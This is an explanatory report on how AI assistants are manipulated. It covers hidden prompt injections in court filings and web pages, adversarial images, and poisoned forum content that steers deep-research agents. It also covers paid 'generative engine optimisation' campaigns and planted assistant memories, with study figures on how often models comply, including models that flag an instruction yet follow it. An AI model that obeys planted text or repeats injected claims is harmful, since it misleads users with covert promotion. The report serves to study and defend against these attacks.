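Judge Spader treated the attempt itself as an abuse and barred the plaintiff from filing documents electronically. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) describes the decision of 6 August, which followed an order requiring the plaintiff to explain the hidden text. Paganini (2026) writes in *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions* that this may be the first known penalty for such an attempt in a US court.

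The judge's reasoning did not depend on whether any AI system had followed the hidden instructions. The law firm Holland & Hart notes that the order compared the conduct to an improper ex parte communication, in which one side contacts the court without the other's knowledge. Opposing lawyers have no chance to respond to an argument hidden from them. The judge also wrote that the court welcomes litigants' use of AI in preparing their filings, so the penalty was for the concealed attempt at influence, not for using AI.

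A lawyer in Salvador, Brazil, hid an instruction in a legal document to try to manipulate the AI system of a labour court in the state of Bahia, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents. The court's system, Galileu, flagged the attempt. The lawyer received fines and faces further investigation.

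Both attempts failed, but these cases can't show how often hidden instructions succeed. Courts publicise the ones they catch, so an instruction that influenced a summary unnoticed would not appear in the record.

### How many planted instructions are on the web?

Khodayari and colleagues searched the public web for planted instructions, using about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, the web archive that Google also used. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for almost 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions and found 27,860 matches. Fewer than half were real, and many of the rest came from tutorials, news articles and other pages about prompt injection. The researchers confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. These are minimum figures, because a search for known phrases misses unusual ones.

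Two further sources, which scan the internet for servers, brought the total to 15,387. Most of them had nothing to do with misleading a user:

| Apparent purpose | Planted instructions | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
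| Replace the AI system's task, for unclear reasons | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote or improve the reputation of something | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 |

An instruction could have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. The reputation group, about a tenth of all the instructions, comes closest to an integrity attack. It includes attempts to promote products or content, make an assistant cite a particular page, and obtain positive reviews. A few job applicants also tried to influence the software that sorts applications. The group's count overstates how widespread these attempts are, because the 542 instructions that demand citation came from only two websites.

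In the Common Crawl results, the website's own operator had placed the instructions in 80.6% of cases. In another 17.6%, they came from someone whose content the site hosts, such as an employer posting a job advertisement. Comments and other contributions from ordinary visitors accounted for 1.8%. Strangers tampering with somebody else's page, as in the example of the tenant's alarm, therefore seems less common than site owners addressing AI readers directly.

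Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year before the crawl, 65.8% already had a planted instruction then. The share was 93.1% three months before the crawl. These figures can't measure growth, because the researchers started from pages that still had an instruction in October 2025 and so missed any page whose owner had removed one before that. Google repeated its own scan on several editions of the archive and found a 32% increase in its "malicious" category between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no totals, and that category covers theft and destruction, so the increase is weak evidence about attempts to mislead users.

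### How often do models follow them?

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow instructions planted in real websites. They picked 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. Of the 5,200 summaries, 81 (about 1.6%) followed the planted instruction.

The models followed the instruction most often when software had reduced the page to plain text. They did so in 3.9% of runs (8% for the smallest models), compared with 1.1% when they received the page's code and 0.2% when they received the full response from the website's server. The researchers think this is because the code contains signs that a passage is hidden from human readers, while plain text makes the passage look like any other part of the page. But the lower figures partly reflect errors rather than resistance to the attack. The full versions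 of many pages were too long for some of the models, and about a quarter of those runs ended in an error and produced no summary.

Commercial models followed the instructions in 0.6% of runs and pointed out the planted text in 25.1%. In six cases across all the models, a model identified the instruction as suspicious in its reply but followed it anyway.

These percentages are far below Gibney's ten out of ten, but the two results are compatible. Khodayari and colleagues used whatever instructions website owners had written, including pranks and crude attempts at disruption, while Gibney wrote a passage for one summariser and one email. The low rate applies to the instructions now on the web and doesn't measure how a model would fare against a determined attacker. The researchers also did not test complete products, which add their own defences.

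A low success rate can still matter for a popular page. If 100,000 people ask an assistant to summarise a page and the hidden instruction works 0.6% of the time, 600 of them get a manipulated answer. This assumes that each request is an independent trial. In practice, a given instruction may work nearly every time on one assistant and never on another.

### Altered images

Models that accept pictures have the same weakness. Such a model converts an image into lists of numbers and processes them in the same sequence as the words of the question. An attacker can put written instructions in the picture for the model to follow, which is indirect prompt injection through an image. An attacker can also make small changes to the picture's colours that a person would hardly notice, if at all. These changes may alter the numbers so that the model responds as if it had seen something else. The two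 methods roughly match two families in the survey by Jain and colleagues, "control and injection" and integrity.

In *Image Hijacks* (2023), Bailey, Ong and colleagues altered images to control the output of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. They used a computer to adjust each image step by step until the model's answers came close to the ones they wanted. They tried four kinds of attack, including one that made the model answer as if a false statement were true, and each kind succeeded more than 80% of the time.

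An altered image can also slant an answer without making it false. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2025), Zhang and colleagues made images that led models to describe what was in the picture, but with a mood or point of view the attacker had chosen. For example, if the tenant gave an assistant a seller's altered photograph of a used alarm, the reply could identify the alarm correctly but play down the scratches and yellowed casing. A user who checked the answer against the photograph would still find that the objects matched the description.

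Bailey and colleagues could read LLaVA's parameters and calculate which changes to an image would work. Most attackers can't do this with ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, because the companies behind them keep the parameters secret, and an image made for one model often fails on another. LLaVA is also a small model from 2023, so the 80% figure doesn't show how today's assistants would respond.

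## How do false claims published online become an AI's answer?

An attacker who wants assistants to recommend the Alder 2 alarm can publish a false claim about it, such as that its sensor lasts ten years, on a page that assistants read. The attack works if the assistant accepts the claim as true, so the attacker doesn't need to plant instructions.

In *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish prompt injection, which gives a model commands to follow, from poisoned retrieval, which gives it false material to cite. A filter that searches pages for commands would therefore miss a false claim. Yang and colleagues argue that models rely too readily on false material that looks authoritative. Their experiment can't show how much an authoritative appearance alone affects the models' answers, because they also instructed the models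 to use the material.

The same weakness can produce errors without an attacker. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. The idea came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit, a site of discussion forums (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*). The joke was older than AI Overviews, so its author can't have been trying to influence them, but someone with a product to sell could post on Reddit for that purpose.

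Chinese officials and journalists call the deliberate version "AI poisoning", and the term covers two mechanisms. In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, distinguishes problems that arise during training from those that arise during retrieval, when the model gathers material for an answer. Lian compares filling the web with slanted pages to giving the model a doctored reference room. Retrieval usually works faster, since a false page can affect answers as soon as a search returns it, whereas false training data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it. A retrieved claim stops affecting answers if its page disappears from the search results.

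### An experiment on deep-research agents

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was an early demonstration on systems that search a fixed collection of documents. According to Zhang and colleagues, it showed that adding a few malicious texts to the collection can make such a system give the attacker's chosen answer to a particular question. Such research generally assumes that the attacker can add documents, which is often unrealistic when a company controls the collection. Anyone can publish on the open web, but a search may never return the new page.

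Zhang and colleagues tested whether text added to user-generated content, such as forum threads and wikis, could influence deep-research agents. These pages already appear in search results, and members of the public can add to them. The agents might seem hard to manipulate because each report draws on many searches, and outsiders can't predict their exact wording.

Zhang and colleagues used 176 questions in 11 topic groups, such as cancelling a subscription, choosing antivirus software, finding a restaurant, investing in cryptocurrency and taking supplements. Many questions within a group were rewordings of one another. They chose topics on which people value advice from other users and on which manipulation might be profitable, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

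They gave the questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which all used Google search results and OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. User-generated content made up 16.7% of the web addresses that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. More than half of that content came from Reddit. The count covers only eight large platforms, so it misses smaller forums where anyone can post.

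Different questions on a topic also led the agents to the same user-generated pages. For each agent, this happened in at least 10 of the 11 topic groups. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. One comment added to such a page could therefore affect reports for people who had asked different questions.

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues built software that sits between an agent and its search engine. When a search returned one of the chosen pages, the software added false text to the agent's copy; otherwise it added nothing. The live web did not change, and no real user saw the text.

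In the main test, the researchers added about 13 words to the short excerpt that accompanies a search result, promoting a business or product they had invented. For example, Co-STORM had recommended several real restaurants when asked for Mexican food near Austin. After the change, it also called an invented restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the altered Reddit page.

### Exposure, citation and mention

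Zhang and colleagues recorded three events for each report:

- Exposure (E) means that a search returned the altered page and the agent received the added text.
- Citation (C) means that the finished report cited the altered page.
- Mention (M) means that the finished report contained the invented name.

A report can cite the altered page for something else on it, so a citation does not always come with a mention. When the researchers altered one page for each agent and topic group, they got these results:

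| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, share of all reports | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation, share of all reports | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention, share of all reports | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mention, share of exposed reports | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The figures for mentions are connected by a simple rule. A mention can occur with or without exposure, so in general

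Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M given E] + Pr[not E] × Pr[M given not E].

No report in the experiment mentioned an invented name without exposure. The second part of the sum is therefore zero, which leaves

Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M given E].

Multiplying the share of reports that were exposed by the rate of mention among them gives about 30.7% for Co-STORM (0.606 × 0.506) and about 21.7% for OmniThink (0.574 × 0.378). Among all reports, the invented name appeared in 22–37%. The paper's abstract describes 38–51% as the share of generated reports that cite the attacker's content, but the results show that it is the rate of mention among exposed reports.

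An agent may recommend a real product without seeing the added text, so the second part of the sum is not zero. Suppose Co-STORM names the Alder 2 in 20% of reports when it has not seen the added text and in 50.6% when it has. If exposure is again 60.6%, the overall share is 0.606 × 0.506 + 0.394 × 0.20, or about 38.5%. The attack has added 18.5 percentage points, less than half of the total, so counting all recommendations would overstate its effect.

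The three agents handle retrieved text differently, which helps explain their results. Co-STORM put every excerpt into its store of research notes, so it cited the altered page in every exposed report. OmniThink selects the passages that most closely match each part of its report, and it often left out the added text. Results also varied with the subject. After exposure, the agents named an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30% of reports, while STORM named an invented roadside assistance service every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be more sceptical about an unknown cryptocurrency, but did not test this.

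Thirteen words are a large part of an excerpt that is normally about 25 words long, so the researchers checked whether the effect depended on the excerpt being short. They gave the agents whole Reddit threads, added about 130 words and altered three pages instead of one. The added text then made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. The invented name still appeared in 30–53% of exposed reports and 18–31% of all reports.

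### How far the results apply to commercial products

Zhang and colleagues studied commercial agents without planting text, because they could not intercept searches that run on a company's own servers and considered it unethical to publish false claims on the live web. They put the same 176 questions to Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research and examined the citations. User-generated content accounted for 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) but only three of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%).

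Gemini's citations show that it reads the kind of page an attacker could change, but not how often it would repeat a false claim from one, which is the other half of the formula. OpenAI's figure may understate how often its agent uses such pages, because an agent can use a page without citing it. Zhang and colleagues also point to a study by Mochizuki and colleagues, in which 7–30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easy for outsiders to modify.

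The percentages in the planting test all come from one small model, GPT-4o-mini, which was well behind the best models when the study appeared in 2026. A stronger model might notice that no other source mentions the invented restaurant, but it might also write a more persuasive paragraph about it. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

The experiment also left out moderators, who might delete a false comment before a search engine lists it. But moderation varies a great deal. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor of the Chinese-language Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade.

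After an early version of the study became public, moderators of a Reddit forum about medical supplements recognised that people were posting there to influence AI answers and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then adapted 460 questions from forums about supplements and similar substances, most of which the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved. They simulated an attack on Co-STORM that promoted a nonexistent compound.

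The agent received the added text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%), and 46 of its reports (10%) named the invented compound. It received the text almost two-thirds less often than in the main test, but when it did, it named the compound about as often (46.5%). The total therefore fell mostly because searches returned the text less often, and little because the agent was cautious about medical claims. The researchers call these mentions recommendations, but their measure only checks for the name, so it would also count a report that warned against the compound.

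### A made-up hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried something similar on real products. He had heard that a single blog post could change what chatbots tell other people, he explains in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a Scientific American podcast interview. He published an article on his own little-visited website. It ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs, with Germain first, and reported the results of a South Dakota contest that never took place.

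Within a day, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* adds that the claim appeared in Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews, while Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Gizmodo leaves open whether Claude was better at filtering out false claims or just slower to pick up the page. A single test can't separate these explanations, because if Claude never retrieved the page, the test didn't show whether it would have repeated the claim.

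Germain had also chosen a subject about which almost nothing else had been published. Researchers call this a data void, a subject with so few reliable sources that unreliable ones dominate search results. A false claim about a well-known phone would have had to compete with hundreds of genuine reviews. The hot-dog test shows that one page can be enough when it has no competition, but it gives little evidence of whether one page would be enough for a widely reviewed product.

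A second reporter's failed attempt fits this explanation. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article ranking herself first, but the assistant she was trying to influence still named Germain. Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then. One was his own BBC article, which may have helped keep the claim in the answers even though it explained that the claim was false.

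A company can correct one famous answer without fixing how its product chooses sources. When Gizmodo later asked about technology journalists who eat hot dogs competitively, Google's AI Overview replied that it knew of no prominent ones. ChatGPT first gave a hypothetical list and, when pressed for real information, called Germain's title misinformation. But Germain had also published an invented ranking of traffic police officers who were good with hula hoops. During the Scientific American interview, host Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for that ranking, and Google's AI Overview described the officers as real.

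Germain also found commercial examples. One brand of cannabis gummies had got AI tools to falsely describe its products as free from side effects. Questions about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and about companies that sell gold for retirement accounts produced answers taken from the companies' press releases. These examples are more troubling than the hot dog example because someone might act on them, but they don't show how often such answers appear.

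On 15 May 2026, Google changed the definition of spam in its web search policies. According to Search Engine Land, the old definition covered attempts to deceive users or raise content's ranking, and the new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) calls the change a clarification that adds no new rules. Ticong (2026), in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, reports that Google says it was already enforcing these rules.

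Most of the examples in Google's policy are about techniques, such as hiding text from human visitors or generating large numbers of pages with little value. A single visible article with a false ranking doesn't closely match any of these, though it could fall under the policy's general definition. The policy also applies only to Google Search, so it can't stop the same article from reaching ChatGPT.

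### The wristband that did not exist

Chinese state television demonstrated the problem on 15 March 2026 in its annual consumer rights gala, which exposes business abuses. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) describes how the programme's reporters invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with a "quantum-entanglement" sensor and other impossible features. A marketing service published more than a dozen promotional articles about it. Within hours, two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband to people who asked about wearable devices.

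According to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, an industry insider produced the material at the broadcaster's request, including reviews by nonexistent customers and endorsements from invented experts. Three days later, several platforms were recommending the wristband. Like Germain's article, the demonstration put a false claim on the live web, which Zhang and colleagues had refused to do. It showed only that the method could succeed, because the broadcaster did not say how many attempts were made and the invented product had no bad reviews to compete with.

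ByteDance told reporters that such services did not affect its chatbot Doubao, and Alibaba said that they did not affect the core reasoning ability of its model Qwen. Alibaba's reply does not address the problem, because a model can reason correctly from a false page and still recommend a wristband that does not exist.

The service in the demonstration sold generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means shaping content for AI models. One provider told the broadcaster that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a product into the top three on almost any AI platform. CGTN, the state broadcaster's English-language channel, reports that some providers also offer to smear a client's competitors with false information. These are sales claims, and nobody has published an independent check of them. A three-month subscription costs 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765),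 according to China Media Project.

Some companies listed on the stock market use generative engine optimization (GEO) services, Caixin Global reported in August 2026. According to a summary on Caixin's site, an executive at a leading provider said that listed companies, their public relations firms and GEO vendors now meet before financial results come out to plan what investors will learn when they ask an AI assistant about the results. A client can use the service to push down bad news about itself or to spread damaging information about a rival, at a cost of about 50,000 yuan a quarter.

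The vendors guarantee that 80–90% of investors who ask about a company's results will see the client's version. By the formula above, an 80% rate of mention requires both exposure and the rate of mention after exposure to be at least 80%. In the excerpt tests by Zhang and colleagues, no agent's rate of mention after exposure was above 62%, even when the researchers altered several pages. The guarantee could still hold for investors' questions, because most pages about a small company's results may come from the company itself. But Caixin attributes the guarantee to the vendors and gives no measurements to support it.

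The summary also cites Anthropic's result with 250 malicious documents, but those were training data, so the result does not show how many web pages an attacker would need to influence an answer through retrieval. The Apollo-9 demonstration needed about a dozen pages.

### What Chinese regulators did next

When the gala aired, China had no regulations specific to GEO. Lawyers writing in GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China* pointed out that existing laws already covered much of the conduct. The Advertising Law forbids false claims and requires advertisers to identify their advertisements as such. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law applies to manipulated reputations, and consumer law gives buyers a right to truthful information. The lawyers expected enforcement to follow, because earlier galas had often preceded official campaigns.

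The following month, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI, as Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported on 30 April. Beijing had run a similar campaign the year before, and MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) notes that the new one also covered data poisoning.

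In July the Cyberspace Administration of China published results from the first phase of the campaign in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, removed more than six million pieces of illegal content, and withdrawn nine open datasets. These totals cover every abuse in the campaign, including unregistered models and unlabelled AI-generated content, so they don't show how many cases involved GEO.

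The campaign also had a political side. China Media Project argues that the term "AI poisoning" joined the vocabulary the Communist Party already used for ideological threats, and that harm to consumers can help justify controls that go far beyond consumer protection. The danger to shoppers is real, but when a regulator counts false advertising and unwelcome political content together, outsiders have a harder time judging what a campaign has achieved.

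Beijing Youth Daily found that by June the exposure had drawn more attention to the trade without ending it. Providers that used to offer to influence a model's answers now spoke of improving the accuracy of a brand's image or managing its sources. Wang Dingtao, who follows the business for an industry association in Beijing, said that since the broadcast clients had become clearer that they wanted AI assistants to mention them favourably and to keep doing so.

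The penalties have been small. ITHome's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reported in October that Shenzhen's market regulator had fined a small GEO provider 50,000 yuan, roughly $7,000, for inventing rankings in bulk. Caixin says one listed company pays about that much for three months of service. A provider with 200 clients could treat such a fine as a business expense unless the authorities also took its profits or imposed fines far more often.

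### Where honest optimisation ends

The marketers have a reasonable case. If people ask an assistant instead of looking through search results, they are unlikely to find a business that the assistant never mentions. Wang told Beijing Youth Daily that many clients are small or new brands that can't afford large advertising campaigns, and that an assistant is unlikely to mention them without help. The maker of a good but little-known alarm may have no better way to reach the tenant than to publish clear and accurate information that an assistant can use.

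Practitioners distinguish "white-hat" from "black-hat" GEO, terms borrowed from search engine optimisation, the practice of moving websites up the search rankings. Song and Wang (2026), in *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么*, a guide from a Chinese business newspaper, describe the white-hat version as good, sensibly structured content that earns a fair recommendation. Black-hat providers spread cheap and often false articles across many small sites and accounts. The guide's main expert works for the newspaper's own AI company, so the distinction comes partly from an industry insider, but it does identify the important issue of whether the content is true.

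The industry's usual measure of success doesn't include whether the claims are true. According to Wang, a provider asks AI assistants about a client's product before and after the campaign, and has basically delivered if the brand now appears with the expected description. A campaign would meet that standard with either an accurate data sheet or an invented laboratory test. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to check that the brand is mentioned, but none to check the claims themselves.

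In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, Chen and Zhu (2026), of a competition law centre at Nankai University in Tianjin, propose a more demanding test for telling optimisation from poisoning. It considers whether the information is true, whether the provider spread it by proper means, whether people can recognise it as promotion, and whether it misleads consumers or harms fair competition. Publishing the same true fact many times is not unlawful in itself, but inventing a ranking, a score or an expert's review is deceptive even if it is published only once.

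The hardest cases involve claims that are true but selective. If the maker of the Alder 2 alarm publishes accurate statements about its price all over the web but never mentions that its sensor lasts only three years, an assistant may conclude that the Alder 2 is the best buy without reading anything false. Chen and Zhu think such a campaign can amount to poisoning if it systematically misleads people. They concede that regulators will find it hard to judge a whole campaign's effect and to prove that it changed an assistant's answers.

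An assistant can also make honest promotion misleading. Germain cites research, which he doesn't name, in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a company's own blog post ranking itself first. Someone who opens such a post on the company's website can see who wrote it and discount the ranking. If the assistant repeats the ranking in its own words, the user may mistake the company's opinion for an independent one. If the company labelled its post clearly, the assistant's operator could do more than the company to prevent this misunderstanding, by telling users who wrote the source.

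Chen and Zhu would divide legal responsibility similarly. A client who orders false rankings, or knowingly allows them, should usually bear the main responsibility, and a provider who helps can't escape responsibility by claiming to offer only a technical service. AI companies should have to deal with illegal content within their control, but should not be liable for everything their products cite. Deleting the original article may not be enough, since copies on other sites can keep the claim in circulation.

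The two scholars also don't think it is necessary to prove in every case that a false claim affected an AI's answer. If a company publishes an invented ranking, a regulator can punish the false advertising without showing that an assistant repeated it or that a customer believed it. This avoids much of the difficulty of tracing an answer back to an attack. But this approach doesn't help the tenant who has already bought the alarm, and it works only against companies that the authorities can identify.

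Even businesses that would prefer honest answers have a reason to use GEO, because a company that stays out may lose sales to a rival that invents reviews. All of them would be better off if none did it. According to China Media Project, the founder of one GEO provider told the state broadcaster that businesses want to go on manipulating AI answers themselves but don't want their rivals to do the same.

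## How can a planted memory change later answers?

A false page about the Alder 2 alarm stops affecting answers once it drops out of the search results. But if an assistant saves the page's claim in its memory for a user, the claim can keep affecting answers to that user until someone deletes it.

### What an assistant's memory contains

A language model's parameters don't change when someone chats with it, so without a memory feature it starts each conversation with no information from earlier ones. An assistant with memory writes short notes about the user and stores them outside the model. A note might record that the user rents a small flat. According to Microsoft, the notes can also include details of past projects and explicit instructions, such as to always cite sources. When the user starts a new conversation, the software adds some or all of these notes to the context.

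Products differ in how they save notes and which ones they later give the model. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants such as ChatGPT, in which the model itself decides whether to save a note, and systems in which a separate program reads the conversation and decides. ChatGPT puts every saved note into the context, while other systems pick the ones that seem relevant to the question.

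An assistant may also keep a summary of past conversations. The programmer Simon Willison had to restart an experiment with ChatGPT in 2025 because it had inferred from earlier chats that Willison was in Half Moon Bay, California. Willison complained that these summaries can invisibly affect a model's output and make the model harder to understand.

Memory poisoning means getting a false or unauthorised note into an assistant's memory store. An attacker without access to the store can still make the assistant write the note, for example through an indirect prompt injection in a document or a link that opens the assistant with a request already filled in.

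### From a click to a purchase

Suppose that in March the tenant reads an article about damp on a home safety website and clicks a "Summarize with AI" button. The tenant's assistant opens with a request already filled in, telling it to summarize the article and to remember the website as a reliable source on home safety. The tenant reads the summary, which is accurate, and closes the window. The assistant has now saved a note about the website alongside the one about the flat.

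Five weeks later, the tenant asks which carbon monoxide alarm to buy. The assistant searches the web as usual, but the note leads it to give more weight to the home safety website, which sells the Alder 2 and ranks it first. The assistant recommends the Alder 2. An investigator who checked the retrieved pages for hidden instructions would find none, because the instruction is in the tenant's memory store.

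The tenant has no reason to connect the alarm with the click, because the two conversations were about different things and the first one went well. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026) that ordinary prompt injection usually stops working when the conversation ends, but an assistant may act on a planted note weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker.

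Saving the claim also changes its apparent source. Microsoft warns that an assistant treats a planted note as a legitimate user preference, so what the website said about itself now looks like the tenant's own opinion.

### What Microsoft found

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies in 14 industries had tried to plant promotional content in the memory of AI assistants. Its researchers found more than 50 distinct prompts of this kind when they reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic. (Later, the same report gives the numbers as 50 and "more than a dozen".) The industries included health, finance, legal services, software, marketing and recipes, and one of the companies sold security products.

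Most of the examples Microsoft printed were instructions to treat a website as an authority on its subject. The most aggressive put a whole advertisement into the assistant's memory, including product features and selling points. Microsoft showed that such links can open Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, and the search it recommends to security teams also covers Gemini. Website owners need no technical skill, because they can add the buttons with ready-made plugins. Microsoft thinks this explains why the practice spread so quickly.

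The count covers attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved a note, or whether anyone's later answers changed. The count would also miss any button whose link nobody had emailed. Microsoft did demonstrate that the method works. After a click, a website it had invented appeared among an assistant's saved memories. Its account of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical.

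Microsoft adds that the effect of these prompts varied between assistants and changed over time. In multiple cases, it says, "previously reported behaviors could no longer be reproduced" in its own Copilot. It doesn't say how many cases, or whether the same was true of other companies' assistants. Stopping an assistant from saving new notes of this kind wouldn't necessarily remove the ones it had already saved.

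### After February 2026

Later reports describe more of these buttons but don't repeat the count. Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* describes two companies that were still using them. One sells software that websites use to ask visitors for consent. The other sells web security and had put "ask AI" buttons on pages comparing itself with competitors. A reader who clicked for a neutral second opinion got a summary based only on the company's own page, along with a request to save the company as a trusted source. Reflectiz sells software that detects such buttons, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but anyone can check a button by looking at its link.

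Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, by the consultant Casey Markee, says that hundreds of bloggers have tried buttons that open an AI assistant. This doesn't update Microsoft's figure, because it includes buttons that only ask for a summary. Markee reports that readers of one popular food site used its buttons 5,416 times to find substitute ingredients, 1,640 times to scale a recipe, 1,531 times to adapt one to a diet and 745 times to get a summary. He doesn't say how many of these clicks also asked the assistant to remember the site.

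Markee argues that if a reader can see the request and chooses to send it, asking an assistant to remember a recipe site is much like bookmarking it, and affects only that reader's assistant. That is a fair description of a button labelled "Remember this site", but not of one labelled only as a summary, because a reader who wants a summary hasn't asked the assistant to remember the site.

The sources also disagree about what happens after the click. Search Engine Land says the reader can edit or ignore the request, while Reflectiz and Microsoft say it runs at once. Both accounts may be right, but for different assistants or different months. If the request waits for the reader to press a key, the reader at least has a chance to notice its second half.

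### How often a planted note changes an answer

The most detailed measurements come from Pulipaka and colleagues, who tested six models on sale in spring 2026. They added text to ordinary documents, such as news articles and court cases, and asked the assistant a normal question about each one. The added text was meant to make the assistant save a false note about the user. In separate tests, they checked whether such a note came back in a new conversation and whether it changed the answers there. These are the results for notes about the user's preferences, beliefs and personal details:

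| Model | Saved, when the model writes its own notes | Saved, when a separate program writes them | Retrieved for a related question | Changed the answer, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 91% | 78% |
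| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 95% | 85% |

All three steps have to succeed, so the chance of a slanted answer is

Pr[slanted] = Pr[saved] × Pr[retrieved given saved] × Pr[used given retrieved].

For GPT-5.5 writing its own notes, this gives 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or about 50%. Pulipaka and colleagues found overall rates of 41–74% across models. The models reached similar totals in different ways. The two GPT models saved almost every false note but were the least likely to act on one, while Claude saved fewer but acted on a larger share of them.

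When the new conversation was unrelated to the note, the overall rate was at most 1%. A note about home safety would therefore hardly ever affect answers to the tenant's questions about cooking. This limits the damage, but it also means the tenant would see few odd answers that might reveal the note.

The high rates depended on text the researchers had refined with an automated search. With a simpler planted text, the GPT models and Claude saved the false note less than 5% of the time when they wrote their own notes, though the other three models still saved it 62–79% of the time. The rates also depended on the product around the model, since GPT-5.5 saved far fewer notes when the researchers gave it a rival assistant's instructions and document format. The researchers had to reconstruct some of these set-ups from leaked or inferred instructions, so the rates may not match those of the real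 products.

The researchers also tried some of the attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. These results confirm that the problem exists in real products, but they don't show how common it is, because the researchers picked attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory. The trial also tested only whether the assistants saved the note.

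Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure how well the buttons in Microsoft's study work. They planted the text in a document, whereas a button sends its request as if the user had typed it, and they didn't test that route. An assistant has more reason to obey its user than to obey a document, so a button might work more often, even with clumsy wording.

### Whether the note lasts

A real user keeps talking to the assistant for weeks after the click, and the planted note has to compete with everything the assistant saves in that time. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MemoryDojo* using AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with software tools. They gave an agent a series of tasks involving email, travel, banking or workplace messages, and planted text once, in something the agent read during the first task. They repeated this with five memory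 systems.

In series of tasks that stayed within one kind of work, a plain version of the text affected between 8% and 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Versions refined for each system affected between 9% and 46%. When the memory already held notes from about 50 ordinary conversations, the text affected only 0% to 5% of later tasks. Letta, which had been the most affected system, was not affected at all.

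A small effect on each task can add up. With these fuller memories, text planted in the memory system Memora affected only about 5% of later tasks, but it affected at least one task in 45% of the series. Yang and colleagues measured whether the agent carried out an attacker's objective, not whether it gave a person bad advice, so their percentages don't apply directly to shopping questions. Still, the comparison suggests that a new user with an almost empty memory is at greater risk than someone with years of notes.

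Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that agents designed to save and retrieve notes more aggressively were easier to exploit. Designers can't easily avoid the problem by choosing a better memory, because the same behavior makes a memory useful.

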